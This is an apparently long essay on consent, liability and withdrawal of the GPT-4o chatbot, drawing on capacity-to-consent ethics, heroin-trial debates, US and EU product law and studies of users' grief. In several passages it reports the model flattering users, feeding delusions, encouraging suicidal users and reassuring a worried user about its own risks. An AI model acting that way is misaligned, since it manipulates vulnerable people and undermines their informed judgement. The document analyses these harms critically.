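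A psychiatric diagnosis does not determine whether someone has the capacity to consent. About half of patients in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one of the four abilities, and people with symptoms of bipolar disorder may be similarly affected. Among patients admitted with depression, 20% to 25% have such an impairment, and milder depression may not impair capacity at all. A rule that barred everyone with a psychiatric history would exclude many people who are able to decide for themselves.

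Feinberg's view that graver risks call for more voluntary choices resembles medical practice, where doctors apply a stricter test of capacity when a bad decision would do more damage. Appelbaum's example is a 75-year-old woman, depressed and perhaps in the early stages of dementia, who refuses the amputation of a gangrenous foot. She may refuse, but because she is likely to die without the surgery, she should have to show a relatively high level of decision-making ability. By the same logic, a subscriber who wants GPT-4o for editing emails needs less scrutiny than one who wants it for company during a breakdown. But OpenAI usually learns how a subscriber will use the model only after the conversations begin.

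Even doctors often fail to notice when a patient is unable to give consent. In one study of 302 hospital patients, as many as 48% were unable to consent to treatment, but the staff caring for them had identified only about a quarter of these. A chatbot company, by contrast, never meets its users. Altman had promised to treat users in a crisis differently, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again* (2025) noted that he had not explained how OpenAI would decide who was at risk.

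A user might agree to the risk while well and become manic two months later. When a hospital patient loses the capacity to decide, doctors turn to the patient's advance instructions or to a relative who can decide for them. A chatbot subscription has neither, so it renews and the earlier agreement still counts as consent, even though the user may no longer be in a state to give it.

### When the product answers the warning

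A chatbot can influence its user's judgement with every reply, and the user relies on that judgement to decide whether to continue. Surgery, by contrast, does not change a patient's opinion of surgery during the operation.

Unlike a cigarette, the chatbot can also respond to the warning about it, as ChatGPT did when Gordon told it he was worried, and can even argue against it.

Automatic reassurance can weaken a warning in the same way that automatic agreement strengthens a delusion. Suppose a notice leads a user to think there is a 30% chance that the model is harming them. They ask the model about it, and it reassures them. If they assume that a safe model is three times as likely as a harmful one to reassure them, their estimate should fall to 12.5%, which removes more than half the effect of the notice. But if the model would have reassured them either way, their estimate should have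 stayed at 30%.

A chatbot can change how users judge whether to keep using it without corrupting their judgement. Friends, books and marriages also change people's judgement about whether to keep them, and a user may come to value GPT-4o for good reasons. A fair check is whether users still want it after some time away, when they have heard from someone other than the model. OpenAI could also stop the model from answering questions about its own risks and show a fixed answer written by people instead.

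### The heroin trials

The closest precedent is a medical trial that supplies heroin to people addicted to it. Researchers in Switzerland and elsewhere have run such trials with patients for whom other treatments had repeatedly failed. Some ethicists doubt that these patients can give the informed consent that the trials require.

In "Cynthia's Dilemma", a 2002 article, the philosopher Louis Charland argued that heroin addiction can undermine a person's capacity to consent to a trial that offers free heroin. If addiction means compulsive use, he wrote, there is reason to doubt that an addicted person can turn down the offer. Addiction may also displace the stable values people need to weigh risks against benefits, so that they give the trial's benefits too much weight. Charland wanted researchers to presume that addicted people lack the capacity to consent unless there was evidence otherwise,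 and suggested that someone else might consent on a participant's behalf. *Problems of Control* finds very similar reasoning in English court cases about patients who refuse treatment for anorexia.

Hall, Carter and Morley (2003), in *Addiction, neuroscience and ethics*, replied that Charland was wrong on the facts. A Swiss trial planned to recruit 40 people for immediate heroin treatment and 40 for delayed treatment, but found only 24 for one group and 27 for the other. After the six-month delay, two thirds of those who had waited turned down the heroin.

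They also objected that Charland's standard for informed consent was too high. He accepted that an addicted person could choose treatment aimed at abstinence, but many people enter such treatment under threat of prison or job loss, and they often overestimate their chances of success. Few parents gave informed consent to parenthood by his standard either, yet people are not barred from having children for that reason.

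Charland (2020), in *A Puzzling Anomaly*, conceded that his call to suspend the presumption of capacity might have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole". He noted that nobody knew whether those who refused clinical heroin had gone straight back to buying it on the street. He argued more persuasively that making a choice does not prove the capacity to make it. Researchers already accept that intoxication and withdrawal can impair capacity. Charland argued that cravings and sudden triggers might also impair it between those states, so a person who passes an assessment on Monday may not be capable on Thursday.

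There is little direct evidence. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez et al., 2016) compared 53 people with substance use disorders to 50 people with no psychiatric diagnosis and found no significant difference in decision-making capacity. About two thirds of the addicted group could consent, according to *Do substance abusers have capacity to consent to participate in research?* (2016). A study of this size can easily miss a real difference, and Charland objected that it did not report how severe the participants' addictions were.

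Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, think both sides pay too much attention to craving. People who could resist heroin may still believe they are bound to fail, and so join a trial because they see no other way out. Henden and Bærøe would therefore assess each person's circumstances instead of making assumptions about addicted people as a group.

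Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, argues that addiction damages people's ability to choose whether to use a drug, but leaves them able to compare two sources of it. Someone addicted to heroin can sensibly prefer a clean, measured dose from a clinic to a bag of unknown strength from the street.

Hall and colleagues argue more convincingly about whether to presume that addicted people cannot consent, since people in the Swiss trial did refuse. But the trial was tiny, and in their reply they do not answer Charland's point that capacity can come and go. It is sensible to let addicted people consent while checking their capacity more than once.

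This applies to GPT-4o only with some care, because nobody has shown that heavy use of the model is a clinical addiction, and most of its users gave no sign of dependence. Krieger's distinction helps with those who were dependent. A user who mainly needs some chatbot to talk to can compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 fairly freely, since both meet that need. A user who loves GPT-4o in particular may feel that switching means going without what they need. Many of the campaigners seem to have felt this way.

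The heroin trials also had a justification that GPT-4o lacks. The clinic replaces a more dangerous supply, and its staff see the patient regularly. GPT-4o's subscribers kept the riskier product when a safer one was available, and nobody was checking on them. If doctors think consent needs protecting in the clinic, it needs at least as much protection for the minority of GPT-4o users who are dependent.

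### Improving consent

The simplest improvement is a short comprehension test before access. Just as doctors ask patients to explain a treatment in their own words, OpenAI could ask users which model is safer, what might go wrong and who could be affected. Users who answered wrongly could read the notice again. This would catch most people who had not read it, with little effort. It would not catch someone who understands the risk but is deluded about their own case, and a determined user could get the answers from ChatGPT. An open question, such as "How would you notice that this was happening to you?", would come closer to testing whether users recognize that the risk could apply to them, though somebody would have to judge the replies.

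A waiting period helps guard against impulsive consent. Krieger recommends taking consent when a person is neither badly intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal, and notes that neither state can compel someone to agree to a treatment that starts far enough in the future. Addicted people also discount future rewards unusually steeply when the alternative is available immediately. One simple model divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose that a night talking to GPT-4o is worth 10, and that avoiding it brings a benefit worth 30 five days later. On the night itself, the conversation is worth 10 and the later benefit is worth 5 (30 ÷ 6), so the person would choose the conversation. A week beforehand, the conversation is worth 1.25 (10 ÷ 8) and the later benefit about 2.3 (30 ÷ 13), so the same person would decide against it.

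A waiting period may not change a user's mind. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, its users unexpectedly had to wait several days, and Gordon greeted the model's return with relief. A week-long wait would also end before many manic episodes do. Appelbaum advises doctors, where possible, to assess a patient at two different times before concluding that they lack capacity. A company could similarly ask for agreement twice, two weeks apart, and grant access only if the user agreed both times.

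Periodic renewal fits the problem better, because the risk can develop after the user has agreed. Access would lapse each month unless the user renewed it on a page outside the chat, without the model's help. The page could show how many hours they had spent talking to the model and how many of those were after midnight. Gordon's last conversation ran from 8 to 28 October, so a monthly renewal on a random date would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling within it. He might well have renewed, but the page would have interrupted the conversation and given him a reason to look at it from outside.

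Involving another person could help users better understand what they are agreeing to when they renew consent. Appelbaum suggests that a trusted friend or adviser can help frightened patients take in information. Boston University describes bringing an impartial third party into the consent process for addiction research. A chatbot user might name a sister or a therapist to receive the same notice. This should probably be optional, because requiring it would exclude lonely users who have nobody to name.

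In a Ulysses contract, a person who is well gives advance instructions for how others should treat them if they become unwell, even if they object at the time. The name comes from the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Some people with bipolar disorder make such arrangements with their doctors. A chatbot user could write, "If I stop sleeping and start talking about a secret mission, move me to the safer model for two weeks and tell my brother."

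These contracts are controversial in medicine because they can mean forcing treatment on someone who is refusing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual rule is that a capable patient's latest refusal overrides any number of earlier agreements. The chatbot version is much milder, since the company would only withhold one product while offering another. The software that it relies on to recognise the warning signs will sometimes be wrong, but a fortnight on a safer model by mistake is a minor inconvenience for most users.

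A user's advance instruction to be left on GPT-4o, however ill they seem, deserves much less weight than an instruction to be moved off it. The company would be relying on an old agreement just when the user may no longer be able to renew it. Altman relied on similar reasoning when he refused to switch off the router in return for a waiver.

Few people would think to write a Ulysses contract before a first episode, and most of the Vanderbilt patients were having their first. So a company could include one in the riskier tier by default and let users edit or cancel it. Cancellation would need a delay of perhaps three days, because otherwise a user could cancel the contract during the crisis it was written for.

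## Would a warning or waiver hold up in court?

Altman refused a user's offer to give up the right to sue in exchange for GPT-4o without the router. The waiver might not have protected OpenAI. American courts often enforce waivers that cover carelessness by a gym or ski resort, but they rarely let the seller of a defective product use one to avoid paying for an injury. A waiver's value therefore depends partly on whether a chatbot is legally a product, which courts have not settled.

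### Warnings and design

People injured by a product usually make two claims. In a failure-to-warn claim, they argue that the seller knew or should have known about a danger and did not describe it adequately. In a design-defect claim, they argue that the seller should have made the product differently.

Courts often judge a design by a risk-utility test, which weighs the harm a safer design would prevent against its added expense and any loss of usefulness. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the law in books called Restatements, which many courts follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it left the product "not reasonably safe". California is harder on sellers because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*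 (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The test compares designs, so a product can do more good than harm and still fail. Suppose that among 100,000 users, one model greatly helps 1,000 people and seriously harms 16, while another greatly helps 990 and seriously harms 8. A court would ask whether helping 10 more people justifies seriously harming 8 more.

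A good warning can defeat a failure-to-warn claim without affecting a claim that the product's design was defective. A sign beside an unguarded saw tells workers about the blade but doesn't protect them if a hand slips. Under the 1998 Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product generally must do so if a warning would leave significant risk. This reasoning applies strongly to chatbots, because a user who is losing touch with reality is in no position to act on a warning.

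The injured person must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. That could be difficult for Austin Gordon's mother, since he already knew about a similar death and kept using the model. His knowledge is much less of a problem for her claim that OpenAI should not have designed GPT-4o as it did.

### GPT-5 as the safer design

A plaintiff who claims that a company could have built a safer product usually needs an engineer to describe that product. In the case of GPT-4o, OpenAI had built a safer model itself and published figures on how much better it was.

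People harmed before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 could point to older models instead. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old with no history of mental illness, who had used earlier versions for months without incident. With GPT-4o, he came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and he spent more than 300 hours talking to it in 21 days. His experience alone is weak evidence for comparing the two designs. The replay test by Moore and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo gave far fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o, would probably be more persuasive.

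They might be able to use GPT-5 as evidence as well. Many courts keep evidence of later safety improvements from the jury, so that companies are not afraid to make them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, where a seller is responsible for a defect even if it was careful. Jurors would still have to decide whether OpenAI could have built a comparable model sooner.

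Against Gordon's mother, OpenAI would find it very hard to argue that a safer model was not feasible, because it kept GPT-4o on sale in the same menu as GPT-5. It released a much-improved version of GPT-5 in October, five days before her son's last conversation began.

OpenAI's best reply is that customers knew about the alternative and didn't want it. The 1998 Restatement lists the range of choice among products as a factor, and a convertible is not defective just because a car with a roof protects people better in a rollover. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, partly because the noise would bother its neighbours, and a reversing bus then injured one of its drivers. New York's highest court held that a product without an optional safety feature may not be defective if the product is reasonably safe in some normal uses and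 the buyer knows it thoroughly, knows the feature is available and is in a position to balance the risks for its own use.

That is the closest legal precedent for tiered access, but it comes from New York and concerns a professional buyer, a bus company that knows the conditions in its own yard. A ChatGPT subscriber does not know how often GPT-4o gives bad answers or how likely one is to harm them.

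### Good whiskey

Sellers of obviously risky goods had an easier defence under the Institute's earlier Restatement, from 1965. Section 402A treated a product as unreasonably dangerous only if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A comment on the section says that "good whiskey" is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but that whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a toxic by-product of distilling, is.

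GPT-4o's defenders could compare it to good whiskey, which is fine for most people, dangerous for a few, and popular because of the quality that makes it risky. But everyone knows that whiskey makes people drunk, whereas in August 2025 few people knew that a program they used for editing emails might feed a delusion. The defence gets stronger as the danger becomes common knowledge, and a prominent notice would help.

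The comparison also assumes that a company can't remove the danger without ruining the product, as with the alcohol in whiskey. But OpenAI reported that it had made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic. If that is right, the flattery in GPT-4o was more like fusel oil, an impurity that distillers can limit, than like alcohol.

A California statute adopts a version of the whiskey rule. It protects sellers of common products "for personal consumption" that ordinary people know are unsafe, such as sugar, alcohol and butter. The legislature removed tobacco from the list in the 1990s. The statute is unlikely to cover a chatbot.

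### What a signature can give up

Assumption of risk is the defence that the injured person knew about a danger and chose to face it. In California, knowingly using a risky product usually reduces the user's damages rather than ending the case. The jury divides responsibility between the user and the seller, and the damages fall by the user's share. A waiver goes further, because the person agrees beforehand not to hold the seller responsible at all.

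*Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) is the leading case on when public policy forbids a waiver. Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release before a university hospital would admit him, and he later sued over the alleged negligence of two doctors. California's supreme court refused to enforce the release. It listed features that make a waiver a matter of public interest: the business is suitable for regulation; it provides an important or necessary service; it is open to any member of the public who qualifies; it has much more bargaining power than the customer; its standard contract offers no option to pay more for protection against negligence; and the customer is under its control. A waiver can be invalid even if only some of these features are present.

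ChatGPT has several of these characteristics, since OpenAI offers it to almost everyone on terms that nobody negotiates. Yet California courts have generally enforced waivers for gyms, skiing and parachuting, which people can do without. A user who dislikes the waiver for a riskier tier can also do without that tier, and use the safer default model on ordinary terms at no extra cost. Tunkl could not buy such protection at any price. A waiver covering only an optional tier therefore has a better chance than one covering all of ChatGPT. It would be weakest against a disabled user who had found no substitute for GPT-4o, because the service is closer to a necessity for that person.

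In California, even a valid waiver can't excuse a company in advance for fraud or deliberate injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's supreme court also refused to let a summer camp's release block a claim of gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A plaintiff would surely argue that a company was grossly negligent if it sold a model after its own tests showed the model was worse in emergencies.

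The rule is much stricter for products. Under Section 18 of the 1998 Restatement, waivers and disclaimers do not bar or reduce valid claims against sellers of new products for harm to people. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a California appeals court had similarly allowed a skier's strict liability claim against the suppliers of rented bindings that failed to release, even though he had signed an agreement accepting the risk.

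The Institute presumed that ordinary consumers lack the information and bargaining power to make a fair agreement of this kind. It left open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power, especially those represented by a strong consumer group, could accept less protection in return for some benefit. A clear notice might supply the information, but a single subscriber who must tick a box to use GPT-5 has no bargaining power.

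### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued in a filing that its app was a service and that the law on defective products did not cover "intangible content and ideas". George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the filing.

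In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she also ruled Google could be liable as a component maker, because its technology was allegedly essential to the app. This early ruling assumed the mother's allegations were true. No appeals court reviewed it, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

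Conway's distinction between expression and design is hard to apply to sycophancy, because a reply like "You did what's right for you" is expression, but training a model on thumbs-up ratings until it produces such replies is a design decision. A lawyer can describe most of GPT-4o's alleged harms either way, and the description may decide the case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) finds that courts are looking at particular features, such as warnings, defaults and safeguards, rather than deciding whether software in general is a product.

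California's record is less encouraging for plaintiffs. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims continue. Other judges need not follow that decision. But if one did and ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, section 18 would no longer help GPT-4o's users, and OpenAI could argue for a waiver under *Tunkl*, which would make a consent gate considerably more valuable to the company.

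### The GPT-4o cases

The lawsuits coordinated in San Francisco, known as JCCP 5431, rely mainly on the theories described above. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, over their son Adam's death, alleges design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Pleading negligence as well protects the plaintiffs if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

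The petition that led San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the cases lists the features the plaintiffs call defective: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability. GPT-5 also has several of these features, so a jury could accept it as the safer alternative only for the ones it lacks.

Many of the plaintiffs' cases concern adults, whose choices a consent gate would be meant to respect. Three of the five people whose deaths are covered by the petition were aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker who survived, spent 63 days in hospital between May and August 2025 after coming to believe he could bend space-time, according to Tech Justice Law's *Irwin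 v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. GPT-4o was the default model for nearly all of that time, so his case does not test whether paying for a riskier model amounts to accepting its risks.

In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The company says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also invoked comparative fault, which would reduce any damages by his share of the blame, and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for material other people provide. The Section 230 defence looks weak to the extent that ChatGPT wrote the harmful text itself.

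The company also relies on its terms of use. They forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and have users agree to use it at their "sole risk", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, said in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that another of OpenAI's terms was meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to users.

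The "sole risk" clause is a poor substitute for a waiver. Its warning not to treat ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth covers factual errors, but doesn't tell users that the chatbot might encourage a suicidal person or feed a delusion. The clause is even weaker against a 16-year-old, because California lets minors cancel most contracts.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o was defective or whether OpenAI's terms limit its liability. The February order that coordinated the cases also paused challenges to the complaints. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was then starting to plan litigation that could take years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths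 Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

The rulings so far are procedural or temporary. A federal judge let a case over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* covers a stalking case brought by Jane Doe, who had agreed to nothing. The judge kept the alleged stalker's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs.

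### When the state sues

A user's waiver does not bind the government. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and build dependency. Florida had sued in June under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and its attorney general's office wants Altman held personally liable.

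A frank warning would probably help OpenAI more against these suits than against a design claim, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk it disclosed on screen. But a notice on one optional model would not correct what the company told parents about ChatGPT as a whole. The suits are broad, covering children's data, medical and tax advice, and misbehaving AI agents, so they may be resolved without any ruling on GPT-4o's paid tier.

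### California's chatbot law and the EU directive

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It applies to systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The law probably covers ChatGPT, although it exempts some bots, such as those used only for customer service.

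The law as passed requires little protection for adults. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and must report on this to the state every year from July 2027. It must remind users to take a break at least every three hours only if it knows they are minors. The law does not require a warning about dependence or delusions, or an adult's consent to a riskier model. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not replace other legal duties, so a company that complies with it can still face a design-defect claim.

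European Union law settles more of these questions in advance. The new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT. It expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it does not let companies exclude or limit this liability by contract. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

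The rules also protect sellers in some ways. A court may reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault. A product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so GPT-5's release alone would not have proved GPT-4o defective. The preamble distinguishes software from information, such as the contents of an e-book, so European courts may hear an argument much like the one in *Garcia*.

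### A verified adult signs

Suppose that in 2027 a 35-year-old Californian wants a riskier chatbot. She proves her age, reads a clear notice, correctly answers questions about it, signs a waiver and pays $20. Three weeks later she has her first psychotic episode and spends a month in hospital. She sues and can show that the chatbot contributed to the episode.

| Her claim | Effect of the notice | Effect of the waiver |
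|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Probably defeats it | Adds little |
| Design defect, if the chatbot is a product | May reduce her damages | Probably none |
| Ordinary negligence | May reduce her damages | May defeat it |
| Gross negligence or fraud | Makes fraud harder to prove | None |

If the chatbot is a product and a jury finds that a safer design was reasonable, she should win despite her signature. If the jury put her losses at $1 million and assigned her 40% of the responsibility for ignoring what she had read, she would receive $600,000. If the court instead treats the chatbot as a service and upholds the waiver, she would receive nothing unless she proved gross negligence or worse. If she had died, the waiver would probably also defeat her family's negligence claim.

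The notice could also help her by proving that the company knew about the danger when it took her money. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer vaguer wording, but that would weaken the company's defence against the failure-to-warn claim and leave her less able to judge the risk.

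## Would taking the model away do more harm?

Withdrawing a riskier model can leave some users worse off, even when the company has good legal reasons to do it. Some of GPT-4o's users said they couldn't manage without it, and OpenAI had no control over what they would turn to next. Drug policy has faced this problem for a century, because people who lose a legal supply of a drug do not always stop taking it.

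### Harm reduction

Harm reduction means reducing the damage done by a risky practice without requiring people to stop it. In 1926 a British committee chaired by Sir Humphry Rolleston concluded that doctors could go on prescribing morphine or heroin to addicted patients who could lead fairly normal lives on a steady dose but not without it. The modern movement dates from the 1980s. In 1984 drug users in Amsterdam began swapping used needles for clean ones to slow the spread of hepatitis, and other cities adopted needle exchanges to slow HIV.

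Supporters of harm reduction judge a policy by the deaths, infections and other damage it prevents, even if nobody quits. They offer help to people who intend to carry on, and usually want those people to have a say in how the service works. The fair comparison is therefore between continued supply and what people will actually do if the supply ends, which may differ greatly from what others hope they will do. That comparison can still favor ending a supply.

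For a chatbot, let r be the yearly risk of serious harm to people using the riskier model. After withdrawal, a share p₁ of them moves to an alternative with risk r₁, a share p₂ to one with risk r₂, and so on, and the loss itself does some one-off harm, T. Over n years, withdrawal does less harm if

T + n × (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) < n × r.

Losing the model does harm once, while switching to a safer alternative prevents harm every year. Suppose the loss seriously harms 8 in every 100,000 users. If GPT-4o causes 16 more serious harms per 100,000 users a year than the alternatives, the higher of the rough estimates given earlier, withdrawal will have prevented as many serious harms as it caused after six months. At the lower estimate of 1.6, this takes five years.

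### The heroin trials

The best evidence for continuing a dangerous supply comes from heroin-assisted treatment, in which patients inject pharmaceutical heroin at a clinic while staff watch. Oviedo-Joekes, Brissette and colleagues (2009) report the Canadian trial, NAOMI, in *Diacetylmorphine versus Methadone for the Treatment of Opioid Addiction*. They recruited people in Montreal and Vancouver who had been dependent on opioids for at least five years and had tried treatment at least twice. They randomly assigned 115 of them to injected heroin and 111 to methadone, a longer-acting opioid that patients swallow. A year later, 87.8% of the heroin group were still in treatment or off drugs, compared with 54.1% of the methadone group. Illicit drug use or other illegal activity had fallen in 67.0% of the heroin group and 47.7% of the methadone group.

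The English trial, RIOTT (Strang, Metrebian and colleagues, 2010), enrolled 127 people who still regularly injected street heroin while receiving oral methadone. It compared supervised heroin injections, supervised methadone injections and an improved version of the oral treatment. Treatment counted as successful if at least half of a patient's weekly urine tests between weeks 14 and 26 showed no street heroin. The success rate was 72% with supervised heroin, 39% with injected methadone and 27% with oral methadone. For roughly every two people given heroin instead of oral methadone, one more met this standard.

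These results are strong evidence that the safer product is not always the better one to supply. But both trials admitted only people for whom the safer product had already failed. The clinics' heroin was also dangerous. Ten NAOMI patients overdosed after their injections and six had seizures, though staff were there to treat them.

### When doctors cut the dose

Evidence on the harm of ending a drug supply comes mainly from the United States, where doctors began reducing long-term opioid prescriptions in response to the overdose epidemic. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021) followed 113,618 patients who had been on a stable, fairly high dose for a year. After a reduction of at least 15%, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose had not been cut. They also had 7.6 mental health crises, such as suicide attempts and emergencies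 involving depression or anxiety, per 100 person-years, compared with 3.3 in the other group. Faster reductions were associated with higher rates of both.

Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020) studied 1.4 million American veterans who had received opioid prescriptions. Among those treated for more than 400 days, patients who stopped were 6.8 times as likely to die of an overdose or suicide as those who continued. Among those treated for 30 days or less, the ratio was 1.7. If attachment to a chatbot works at all similarly, losing access would be riskiest for long-standing users.

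These patients were not randomly assigned to stop or continue. Doctors often cut a prescription because a patient is already misusing it or becoming unwell, which would make the cut look more harmful than it was. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) designed their analysis to imitate a randomised trial and found a much smaller effect. Tapering raised the risk of overdose or suicide by about 0.15 percentage points over 11 months, or about 150 extra events per 100,000 patients, so even a gradual reduction may not be safe.

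Part of the danger is also specific to drugs. Opioid tolerance falls during a break, so a person who goes back to their old dose can die of an overdose. Returning to a chatbot carries no comparable risk. The mental health crises are a more relevant warning for AI models, although withdrawal and untreated pain presumably caused some of them.

### Losing a companion

When the companion app Soulmate announced in 2023 that it would close in about a week, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 users. Most described the closure as a complicated loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to rebuild their companion on another service.

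Replika kept its companions but changed how they behaved. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play for everyone, and companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts from before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. Moderators on Reddit, where many users gathered, posted links to suicide hotlines. These users were unusually attached to their companions. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people recruited from Replika forums and found that they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

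People wrote about GPT-4o in the same way in August 2025. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, sorted 150 posts from the first 48 hours after its removal, with a language model as second coder. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and complaints about the company. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed a bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user mourned a companion called Rui, who they believed could not exist without GPT-4o.

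Lai also found that some of the anger was about how the model was removed. Among posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such language, so the 52% is a rough estimate. Posts that mentioned lost choice did not clearly express more grief. Giving users a say might therefore reduce the protest without doing much for those who are grieving.

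These studies establish that many of the people who posted felt real grief, but like Wu's study, they can't show how common it was among everyone who lost the model.

### Does the distress last?

A company should take a user's grief seriously even if the user cries for a week and then recovers. But if a user attempts suicide, or is still unable to work six months later, that harm could outweigh the benefits of a safer model for many other people.

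*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the short-term effects. It identified 30 occasions when a company changed or closed an AI companion. For 19 of these, the researchers used software to classify the language in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant to allow for wider trends.

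After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change, about 1.1% would afterwards. The margin of error for suicidal thoughts runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise. The increase was larger when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself.

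Some of the distress faded quickly. Do and colleagues estimate that the rise in stress would disappear after about 15 days. Loneliness rose more when companies gave users no practical help with the change, but they estimate that this difference would close in about ten days. They found no clear sign that suicidal language faded similarly. Their data stop after two weeks and describe forums, whose members may change, so the data cannot show whether any individual recovered or came to harm. The researchers also mostly selected changes that had visibly upset users, so the average effect they found is probably larger than it would be for changes in general.

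No published study appears to have followed GPT-4o's users after OpenAI withdrew the model on 13 February 2026. Duchesne and Xu's second survey ended at that point, though it would have been easy to repeat it with the same people in May.

Keeping an AI companion may also do lasting harm, though it causes no grief at the time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The finding is uncertain because nearly two thirds of the original group did not return, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the app more. Still, it is a reason not to treat relief at a model's return, such as Austin Gordon's, as proof that the model is good for the user.

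### Where the users went

Most GPT-4o users presumably stayed with ChatGPT and used a newer model, since that required no effort. Others tried to recreate their companion in the new model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) studied 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 17% were about updates and loss. Members advised one another to save important conversations, ask the companion to describe its own style, and paste that description into the next model's instructions. Some said this had preserved their partner in the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while others said the result seemed like a stranger.

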